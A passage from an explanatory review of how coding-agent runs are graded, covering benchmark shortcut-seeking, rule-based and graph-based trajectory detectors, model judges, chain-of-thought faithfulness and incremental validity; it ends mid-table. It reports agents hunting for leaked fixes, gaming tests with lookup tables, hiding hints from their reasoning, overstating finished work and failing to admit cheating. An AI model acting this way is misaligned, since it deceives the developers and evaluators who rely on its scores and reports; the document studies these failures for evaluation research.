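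| DeepSWE | no | no | 57.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSWE | yes | yes | 59.9% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSWE | no | yes | 58.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Writing original tasks worked well. The agent still tried to find a shortcut in about three quarters of the DeepSWE runs, but there was rarely one to find. On the older tasks, cutting off the internet lowered the score by almost 13 points but did not reduce the agent's attempts to find shortcuts.

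The instruction sharply reduced the attempts, but its effect on the use of memory is hard to judge. When the model had no internet access, the instruction cut the share of runs resolved with a shortcut from 26.3% to 6.6%, but the resolve rate rose slightly. Either the model could solve those tasks without help, or it still used what it remembered and stopped writing about it. The judges can't tell from the trajectory which of these happened.

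Using private code helps against memorisation, but it doesn't by itself stop agents from looking up fixes. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports that the company Superconductor built a benchmark from its own code, and agents recovered fixes from its history and pull requests. Closing one route may leave others open. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Poolside reports that it sealed the repository history in SWE-bench Pro and then found further shortcuts, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

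Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models on 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, without access to the internet or the projects' later history. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks. These searches failed, so they were visible only in the trajectories, not in the patches or scores. Claude Opus 4.8 did not search, although Cursor had caught it retrieving fixes in most of its runs. The setting may explain the contrast, since Gui's agents had different instructions and could only read the code and propose a solution.

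### Reading the trajectories

Reviewing trajectories can catch a lookup that the environment failed to prevent, but it is expensive. Some evaluations use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, according to Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, which is far more than people can read. Reviewers can still check a sample. The chance that they find nothing in it is:

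```
chance of finding nothing = (1 − share of bad runs × share of bad runs they notice)^n
```

If 5% of runs are bad and people notice 80% of those, the chance of finding nothing in 75 runs is 0.96^75, or about 5%. So if people read 75 runs and find nothing, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of runs are bad. With a model that detects only half of the bad runs, equally strong evidence would take about 120 runs.

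Reviewing a sample of runs doesn't identify which of the others to discount, so evaluators use models to read every run. Mohl and colleagues compared two such models with human reviewers on several benchmarks, looking for runs in which the agent had access to the answer. GPT-5.4 caught 70% of these runs and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. If the agent had access to the answer in 50 of 1,000 runs, GPT-5.4 would catch 35 of them and wrongly flag 152 others, and a person would have to check all 187 flagged runs.

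Ludwig and colleagues' three judges did better, agreeing with people on 87.8% of decisions about whether an agent had attempted a shortcut. Test exploitation seems harder to catch in large projects. In ImpossibleBench, model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Some agents justified breaking the instructions as "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted that explanation.

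A fixed rule takes less work and is easy to apply consistently. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) can't fully block some agents' access to the history, so it fails any of their passing runs whose trajectory contains either of two common commands for viewing it. But this also penalises an agent that checks the history only to find out why someone wrote the old code, and Gui counts routine browsing of the history as honest work. Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't settle the matter either, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models in its cybersecurity tests didn't reliably admit to cheating.

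Once reviewers have found the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a reliable measure of what the model could do.

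## How is the record of an agent's work graded?

Reviewers can check a trajectory for more than cheating. The two successful runs that Shu and colleagues compared fixed the same pytest issue, one in 10 steps and the other in 49. To say how much better the shorter run was, a grader has to score each log.

There are three main ways to grade the record of an agent's work. A grader can use fixed rules to detect named patterns, such as a long stretch of searching. It can compare the run with others known to have succeeded. Or a language model can read the log and check it against a rubric.

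### Fixed rules

Shu and colleagues' tool, TraceProbe, first translates logs from different agents into a common format. The format has nine types of action: reading, writing, searching, running commands, planning, moving around the project, fetching outside material, starting a sub-agent and reasoning. Each action also gets a label for its outcome. For example, a write gets the label "survived" if it lasts to the end of the run and "reverted" if a later write replaces it.

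Detectors then search the labelled steps for patterns that often mean trouble when people debug code. Shu and colleagues applied them to 2,500 trajectories, which came from running five combinations of model and harness on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These are five of the detectors:

| Detector | Rule | Resolved runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no write or check in between | 41.1% | 56.1% |
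| Re-read churn | At least 3 reads of the same file within 10 actions, with no write to it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% |
| Tool oscillation | At least 2 read-write-read cycles on one file in which the write failed or didn't last | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Unsupported completion claim | The agent's final text calls the work done, but no check succeeded after its last change | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| No final check | No recognised check after the last change and within the final 5 actions | 63.2% | 58.2% |

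A check here is a command that validates the code, usually by running tests. Agents skipped the final check more often in successful runs than in unsuccessful ones, although skipping it sounds like a bad habit.

The search loop was the clearest sign of failure, though still a weak one. Runs with a search loop failed 34% of the time, compared with 22% for runs without one. Search loops were about twice as common on tasks that would take a person more than an hour (67.6%) as on those that would take less than 15 minutes (34.2%). A loop may therefore reflect the task more than how well the agent worked.

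A common measure of how well a score separates good cases from bad ones is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the score ranks a random good case above a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Suppose the only thing known about two runs, one resolved and one failed, is whether each had a search loop. The detector ranks them correctly if only the failed run had one, and it can't separate them if both did or neither did:

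```
AUC = 0.589 × 0.561 + ½ × (0.411 × 0.561 + 0.589 × 0.439)
    = 0.330 + 0.245
    = 0.575
```

That is only a little better than guessing, so Shu and colleagues present the detectors as a way to choose which runs to inspect, not as a way to predict failure.

When the same rules were applied to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, search loops were again more common in failed runs. But tool oscillation and unsupported completion claims, which had been more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, were more common in successful ones. So a rule that helps identify failed runs on one benchmark may be misleading on another.

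The rules also depend on recognising what a command does. TraceProbe found a successful check in fewer than 5% of runs for every combination of model and harness, even though the two best combinations solved more than three quarters of the tasks. Either tests rarely ran cleanly in the agents' environments, or TraceProbe failed to recognise most of the successful ones.

The labels are more useful for comparing harnesses. In OpenCode, 17.6% of GPT-5.4's actions failed and it solved 64.2% of tasks, compared with 8.0% and 78.4% in Codex. OpenCode looks more efficient if you count only steps, because GPT-5.4 took a median of 14 per task there and 24 in Codex.

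### Graphs of runs

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action is a point, and arrows connect each action to the next. If the agent repeats an earlier action, the arrows form a loop. Other arrows show how the places the agent visited are related, such as a file being inside a directory. Six measures describe the graph's size and shape, including the number of distinct actions, the number of loops and their average length.

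The method also sorts actions into localization (finding the bug), patching and validation, and writes the run as a short code. In one example, two agents fixed the same Django issue. The first run's code is L₅P₅LPV, which means five steps of localization, five of patching, one more of each, then validation. The second run's code is L₆P, with no V because the agent never tested its patch. Both agents had instructions from the harness to finish by testing, so the method flags the second run for departing from the plan.

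Two of the researchers and GPT-5 separately labelled each kind of action with the phase it belongs to, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. The researchers also inspected 15% of the graphs by hand to see which suspicious patterns were really inefficient. They kept nine, all from localization or patching, and rejected every pattern flagged during validation. One of the nine was repeated failed edits to the same file, which one agent attempted 183 times before it ran out of budget.

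Across 4,000 runs, with two harnesses and four models, failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose successful and failed runs looked very similar because it explored widely and tested repeatedly even when it succeeded. It solved more tasks than weaker models but also showed more of the inefficient localization patterns, so a grade that penalised those patterns could mark down the most capable model for being thorough.

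Liu and colleagues also used the graphs to intervene during a run. A monitor warned the agent when it was repeating itself, stuck in one phase or skipping a step of the plan, and in some cases it cancelled the agent's last action. They tested this on 86 cases where an agent had repeatedly shown these problems. The share of cases solved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

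However, the comparison favours the monitor. Without it, a case counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all of its problematic runs, of which there were at least two. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task would succeed in both of two runs only 9% of the time, so a single monitored run could look much better even if the monitor did nothing. The fall in the number of steps is better evidence, because the unmonitored figure is an average over runs. For the model Devstral, the average fell from 99.5 steps to 39.6.

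A graph can also help a person read the log. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes an interactive viewer that reduces logs averaging about 35,700 lines to graphs of about 35 points. It reports preliminary evidence that people diagnose runs better with the viewer than with the raw logs.

### Checking the rules against people

He and colleagues had people look for ProcBench's 11 defects in 200 trajectories, which allows a more direct test of its detectors. The trajectories came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench and AndroidBench. One defect is the duplicate step, where an agent repeats nearly the same action although nothing has changed. Another is the dead step, whose result doesn't affect anything the agent does later. A third is the weak tool, which the model has but struggles to find or use.

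Before the third reviewer settled disagreements, the first two had an overall kappa of 0.65, ranging from 0.77 for duplicate steps to 0.47 for weak tools. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The detectors had trouble with the same defects. Their AUC, the chance that a detector scores a run with the defect higher than a run without it, was 0.92 for duplicate steps and 0.68 for weak tools. These figures appear to cover all 200 runs, including the 80 that He and colleagues used to tune the detectors, so results on new runs could be worse.

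ProcBench also scores "control preservation," meaning whether a person could follow the run, interrupt it, correct it, undo its effects and take over. He et al. describe this score as a proxy and report no test in which people tried to step in.

Ranking 11 combinations of model and harness by ProcBench score gives almost the same order as ranking them by results. In the published scores, only two neighbours swap places, and their outcome scores differ by 0.001. ProcBench can describe how these systems differ, but it adds almost nothing to a ranking by results.

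### Comparing a run with successful ones

In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use other agents' successful runs as the standard for grading a run. They collected 2,614 trajectories from eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in the OpenHands harness. Their method, AgentLens, needs several successful runs of the same task, so they could use only 47 of the tasks, with 1,136 passing and 679 failing trajectories.

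AgentLens starts by labelling each step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on earlier steps. Reading a test file counts as exploration before the agent has edited anything, but it can count as verification afterwards. To check these rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. At least two thirds of them agreed on 192 steps, and the rules gave the same label for 93.8% of those. Only eight of the steps were implementation, so the test provides little evidence about that label.

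AgentLens then merges at least five passing runs into a tree of accepted paths. For the median function, suppose one agent reads the file, rewrites the function and runs the tests. Another reads the file, looks up Python's statistics library, calls it from the function and runs the tests. The tree accepts both paths, which share their first step and then split. Steps can match without being identical, for example when two agents read overlapping parts of the same file or use different search tools to look for similar text. When AgentLens scores a passing run, it leaves that run out of the tree.

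Part of the score is for coherence, or how steadily the run moves forward:

```
coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks)
            × (1 − blind retries / all moves between steps)
```

Going from exploration to implementation, for example, is a forward move, and going back is a backtrack. A blind retry repeats an action without a new approach. Suppose an agent reads the median function, edits it and runs the test, which fails. It then reads the function again, corrects it and reruns the test, which passes. The agent has made four forward moves and one backtrack, so its coherence is 0.8, and it loses a fifth of the marks for ordinary debugging.

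AgentLens combines coherence with five other parts into a score from 0 to 100. Coverage is the percentage of steps on the closest accepted path that the run matched. Stage completeness is the share of that path's stages, such as verification, that the run matched at least once. Workflow similarity compares the order of the stages, and structural alignment compares the individual steps, giving some weight to their order. The last part is 100 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed. Here is the calculation for an invented run:

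| Part | Value out of 100 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| Coherence (0.7) | 70 | 0.25 | 17.5 |
| Stage completeness (1.0) | 100 | 0.18 | 18.0 |
| Workflow similarity (0.6) | 60 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| Structural alignment | 60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| Passed the tests | 100 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | | **71.2** |

A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" below 47. The invented run barely qualifies as Ideal, although it matched only half the steps on the closest path. With a coherence of 0.65 instead of 0.7, it would score 69.95 and be Solid.

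AgentLens bases 65 of its 100 possible points on resemblance to earlier runs. It therefore has a milder version of the problem with BLEU, which gave patch C a low score because the patch didn't look like the reference. Using several successful runs helps, but an agent can still find a good approach that isn't in any of them.

### The Lucky Pass

By this method, 20.2% of the passing runs were Ideal, 69.1% were Solid and 10.7% (122 runs) were Lucky Passes. The models differed widely, and ranking them by the average score of their passing runs gave a different order from ranking them by pass rate:

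| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
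| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

GPT-4o rose from last place to third. It also came third on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, so it probably didn't rise just because it solved only easy tasks, where it is easier to work tidily. Its failed runs scored fairly well too, so it seems to have worked in an orderly way even though it usually didn't find the fix.

The name "Lucky Pass" suggests an agent that stumbled on the answer. Sahoo and colleagues use fixed rules to sort the 122 runs into five categories, and several of these don't fit that description:

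| Category | Runs | Share | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 34.4% | Repeated attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | A partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | A quick fix with no check afterwards |
| Different but valid | 15 | 12.3% | A sound solution by an unusual route |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | A very long, unfocused run |

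If the incomplete fixes really are incomplete, they are false positives of the outcome grade, and better tests would catch them without anyone reading the trajectory. But the rules classify a fix as incomplete based on the recorded steps and how they compare with the accepted paths, and nobody labelled the categories by hand. Some of these patches may be complete fixes that took another form.

The different but valid runs are false alarms. In one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 because it matched only 11.3% of the accepted path. Without this category, the share of Lucky Passes falls from 10.7% to 9.4%. Removing the incomplete fixes as well leaves 66 runs, or 5.8% of passing runs.

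Even some of those 66 weren't obviously lucky. In one case of excessive exploration, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix in Django and passed the relevant tests at step 43, then continued needlessly for another 57 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs. It may have guessed the fix or recognised the bug immediately, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

There is also a problem with the records of one task, an issue in the Python library requests that accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. GPT-5.3-Codex's run has six recorded steps. The last creates a script to reproduce the bug, and none changes the library. Sahoo and colleagues say that GPT-4.1's run on the same task contains no edit either. Both runs count as passes, even though SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests should fail on unchanged code. The logs may be missing an edit, the recorded results may be wrong,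 or the tests may give inconsistent results, but none of these would make the agent lucky.

The boundaries between the tiers are partly arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues call the cutoff of 70 a reporting convention. They took the cutoff of 47 from a different AgentLens score, where a value of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study. The tier score also gives every passing run 10 points for passing, so a Lucky Pass is a run that earned fewer than 37 points for everything else. The Lucky share also depends on which runs are used to build the trees. It was 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt them from a different selection.

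Bad habits don't reliably separate the tiers either. Sahoo and colleagues describe Lucky Passes as runs with regression cycles, blind retries, missing verification or steps in the wrong order. But regression cycles, in which an agent goes back over earlier work, appeared in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky ones. Blind retries were also slightly more common in Ideal runs, though each one wasted 2.7 steps there, compared with 11.4 in Lucky runs. Ideal runs tended to be longer and more thorough, which gave the agent more opportunities to repeat something.

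To check the method, the researchers tested whether the other AgentLens score, which doesn't include the result, could separate passing from failing runs. Its AUC was 0.766. A simpler method, which compares each run with every available passing run and keeps the best match, did better, at 0.805. But AgentLens also shows where a run left the accepted paths, which a single similarity score can't do.

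Neither AUC shows that Ideal runs are better work than Lucky ones. Showing that would require a separate standard, such as experienced programmers grading the runs without seeing the scores, or evidence that the score predicts something beyond the result and the cost. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using the tiers to choose training examples, but they haven't tested that. The rankings stayed much the same when they changed the tasks and the trees, so AgentLens seems to measure a consistent difference between models, though it is much less clear that the difference is luck.

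### A model as the judge

It is hard to tell why an agent took a step using only rules and accepted paths. TraceProbe therefore has two optional detectors that use a language model to label each step's purpose. Shu and colleagues exclude these detectors from their main claims because the labels could change with the model or its instructions.

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model do all the grading. An ordinary model judge reads what it is given and returns a verdict, but theirs is an agent, so it can also gather evidence. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), such a judge can follow the intermediate steps of the agent it is grading, reason about that agent's log of actions and use tools.

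The rubric came from DevAI, a set of 55 small projects in AI development with 365 requirements. One project asks for images with hidden text. The agent must write the script that generates them, save images at the right resolution, and then create some that contain the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before it. Grading the requirements individually gives partial credit for an unfinished project and shows where the agent got stuck. OpenHands, running GPT-4o, met 42.9% of the requirements when each one counted separately, but 28.7% when a requirement counted only if everything it depended on was also met. It completed one of the 55 projects.

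To validate the judge, three experts first graded three agents' work separately. Any two of them disagreed on about 10% to 30% of the requirements. They then debated until they reached a consensus. The agent judge agreed with that consensus about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary model judge, and came closer to it than the experts' first verdicts did. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the agent judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, while the experts cost $1,297.50 and took 86.5 hours.

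Agreement of 90% is less impressive because the agents failed most of the requirements. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts on 63% to 79% of requirements, depending on whether dependencies are considered. The agent judge clearly did better than that, but the ordinary judge's 70% may be no improvement.

The test also provides little evidence about how well a model can grade the way an agent works. DevAI's requirements mostly describe what the agent must produce, such as a script in a certain file or an image of a certain size. The judge may use the trajectory as evidence, but its verdict is closer to a detailed outcome grade. A judge could instead be asked whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code, or had a good reason to rerun the same test. Agreement about finished files doesn't show that a model can answer those questions reliably, and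 ProcBench's reviewers often disagreed on similar ones.

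## Can a model's stated reasoning be graded?

To decide whether an agent had a good reason to rerun a test, a grader has to read what the model wrote about the rerun. Unlike the command log, that text is the model's own account, and it can leave out what led to the patch.

Many graders never see a model's full chain of thought, because vendors typically hide it in commercial models. For this reason, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied only models with public weights in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*.

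### Four checks on one piece of reasoning

Suppose the agent that wrote patch D reasoned that the median of an even-length list is the average of its two middle values, that the old function returned only the upper one, and that the new code averages the two. It also noted that a trial run on `[1, 2, 3, 4]` returned 2.5. All of this is true, and the log confirms the trial run. But the patch also removes the call to `sorted`, which the agent never mentioned in its reasoning.

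| Check | Question | Result for patch D |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Is each statement true, and does each step follow? | Yes |
| Support | Do the steps justify the patch? | No, nothing justifies dropping the sort |
| Match with the log | Did the tools return what the text says? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect what produced the patch? | The text alone can't settle this |

A grader could easily pass this reasoning, because nothing in it is false. To catch the fault, the grader has to compare the reasoning with the patch and notice an omission. *ReCode* (2025) prompts its judge to do something close to this, by checking whether the plan is sound and whether the code carries it out.

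### Does the reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to check because nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer. Researchers instead introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to their questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, it can't have depended much on the altered text. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

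*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that newer reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, mention cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than other models do. But they still often omit them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

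Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low faithfulness isn't a fixed property of reasoning models. The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

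The grade also depends on which text the grader reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user didn't. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it. These figures come from a keyword search, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. The chain of thought may therefore disclose the hint's influence less often than the figures suggest. A grader that sees only the final answer will still miss most of the acknowledgements.

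These tests may not carry over well to code. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without much reasoning, but fixing a bug takes many steps, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models tend to write out their reasoning for such tasks. However, Young describes an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A remembered fix is a very helpful hint for a coding agent, so if the same pattern holds for code, the agent will often not acknowledge it in its reasoning.

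*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides some direct evidence from code. It describes a small model, Gemma3-4B, trained with rewards for passing tests it could see. The model often learned to write a lookup table of the expected answers, the equivalent of storing 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. A grader could have found the shortcut in the code but not in the reasoning.

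### Checking claims against the log

A coding agent's statements about its own work are easier to check than its motives. If it writes that all tests pass, the log should contain a test run, made after the last edit, with no failures.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents gave to developers in real working sessions against the records. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or don't support it, which differs from the word's meaning in the hint experiments. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

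Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, few were pure inventions, but 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one summary line and announced "All clean," but that line also appears when there are errors. The sample includes only claims that users noticed were wrong, so subtler errors are probably underrepresented.

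Other studies suggest that agents rarely claim to have run tests they didn't run. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the log was readable. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. A grader that only checks whether tests ran would therefore miss most of what Yang and colleagues found. A grader also has to check what the tests covered and which version of the code they ran on.

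Claims of success deserve the most attention. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure was contradicted. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it handed in differed from every version it had run.

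Yang and colleagues also automated the check. Their detector gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the log up to that point and guidance based on the kinds of error they had found. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. Some of the remaining disagreements between the detector and the human annotators reflect different standards. In one report, the agent said that the command `npm install` had created a certain file, as it normally does. The detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed, while the annotators accepted it.

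### How well model judges find mistakes

Finding where an agent went wrong is harder than checking a claim, because the judge has to search the whole trajectory for errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 148 trajectories, some from SWE-bench tasks and the rest from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. Four people with debugging experience labelled 841 errors by location and type. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA trajectories and 5% on the SWE-bench ones when it had to get both location and type right. The SWE-bench trajectories averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight judges couldn't process them.

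Newer models given the whole trajectory did no better. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), only 1.4% of the errors GPT-5.4 reported on the SWE-bench trajectories matched a human label in both location and type. When the same model judged the steps separately, as part of a system that also assessed the whole run, 63.8% matched. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, so they have an interest in the result, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the length of the trajectories.

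Some of the judges' low scores on TRAIL also come from its labels. Madvil and colleagues found that when a model wrote a malformed command, TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked the error at the step where the model wrote it and sometimes at the step where the tool rejected it. A judge that picks the other step gets no credit. Formatting mistakes and disobeyed instructions, such as printing the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of its first 20 entries, make up 42% of TRAIL's errors. These may not affect whether the fix works.

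Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, set a simpler task, which was to find the first mistake in a run. Their benchmark includes 600 SWE-bench trajectories, of which 306 contain a mistake according to human annotators. These are the results for four of the six judges, with the false alarm rates worked out from the published precision and recall:

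| Judge | Flawed runs flagged | Sound runs wrongly flagged | First mistake located exactly | Located within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | about 55% | 21.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | about 48% | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 62.1% | about 34% | 12.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | about 17% | 7.2% | 17.3% |

GPT-5.5 caught more of the flawed runs than any other judge, but it also flagged more than half of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 raised few false alarms but missed two thirds of the flawed runs. Neither would be much use as the sole grader. The task isn't hopeless, though, because a small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on human labels of this kind located mistakes better than the much larger judges.

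Asking a judge repeatedly doesn't help much. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked one model 40 times per trajectory to identify the critical step, and the majority vote was right 29.6% of the time. The paper's own method came within five steps of the critical step in 72.8% of cases. That is too imprecise for automatically penalizing a single step, but it would save a person a lot of reading.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in model judges: they tend to prefer the answer they see first, longer answers, and answers from their own family of models. Order alone can change an answer's win rate by as much as 25 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts reduces the order bias, but not the other two. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the way an agent describes its work can also sway a judge's verdict.

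### Reasoning as a pointer to what should be checked

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who respond to the faithfulness results by arguing that a chain of thought can be incomplete and still informative. A grader can use the reasoning without trusting it. For example, if the model writes that a function handles empty lists, the grader can run the function on an empty list.

Wang and colleagues measured how often coding models make false claims in their reasoning. They ran four models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and used a language model to pick out every statement in the reasoning that the repository, the task description or a library's documentation could confirm or refute. They found 191 such claims per run. An agent with access to the original code then looked for evidence on each one. After the researchers corrected for false alarms they found by hand, at least 9.6% of the claims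 were false. The rate was 5.5% for claims about what the task required and 13.5% for claims about how the existing code worked.

Counting false claims would be a poor way to grade a run. Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one false claim. They often succeeded anyway because the agent later corrected itself or because the patch didn't depend on the claim. Better models also made more false claims. Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 tasks, compared with 44 for Qwen3.6-27B, but made 2.3 times as many false claims, partly because it wrote more about how the code worked. A grader that deducted marks for each false claim could easily rank the weaker model higher.

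A few of the claims mattered a great deal. Two researchers examined the 188 failed runs and, in 127 of them, traced a defect in the patch to a false claim. They then replayed each of these runs to just before the agent submitted its patch, and corrected one claim. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of the replays, usually with a small edit. This doesn't prove that the claim caused the defect, since being told the relevant fact might have helped the agent regardless of its earlier reasoning. But it does show that the researchers could use the reasoning to find what to correct.

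One task was to reserve certain tags for privileged users in the forum software NodeBB. On whether upper and lower case mattered, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote "Probably exact" in its reasoning. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so with exact matching an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. The benchmark's tests don't cover this. In another run, the same model left a known side effect in its patch because "tests won't check", and the patch passed. Wang and colleagues suggest searching the reasoning for phrases like these and inspecting the corresponding patches, even when they pass every test.

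It is hard to know which claims to follow up. In the failed runs, the researchers could link only about one false claim in 26 to a defect, and they had the failing tests and a working fix to guide them, which a grader looking at a new patch does not. Correcting every claim they had linked to a defect fixed only 22 of the 188 failed runs, because many patches had other faults too.

In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim behind the defect. One agent correctly listed a function as one it had to move to a new file, then deleted it from the old file but never added it to the new one. Patch D could belong to either group. If the agent wrote that callers always pass a sorted list, a grader can check that claim by looking at the callers. If it dropped the sort without comment, the grader has no claim to check and must find the bug by reading the patch or running it on `[4,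 1, 3, 2]`.

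## Does a process grade add anything once the result is known?

By the time anyone grades a trajectory, the tests have usually run and the harness has logged the run's cost. Grading the process costs extra, so it needs to add information beyond the result and the cost. Most evidence about process graders doesn't address whether it does. AgentLens, for example, could separate passing runs from failing ones fairly well, but a team that has run the tests already knows which runs passed.

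### Incremental validity

Psychologists call this requirement incremental validity. A new psychological test is worth giving only if it improves on predictions made from information people already have. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by Lee Sechrest and applies it to coding agents.

A score can correlate with quality and still add nothing. Suppose there are 200 runs, and half of them pass the tests. Half of the passing patches are right, and none of the failing ones are. A judge gives high scores to 80 of the passing runs and 20 of the failing runs, but within each group it chooses at random:

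| Runs | High score | Right among these | Low score | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
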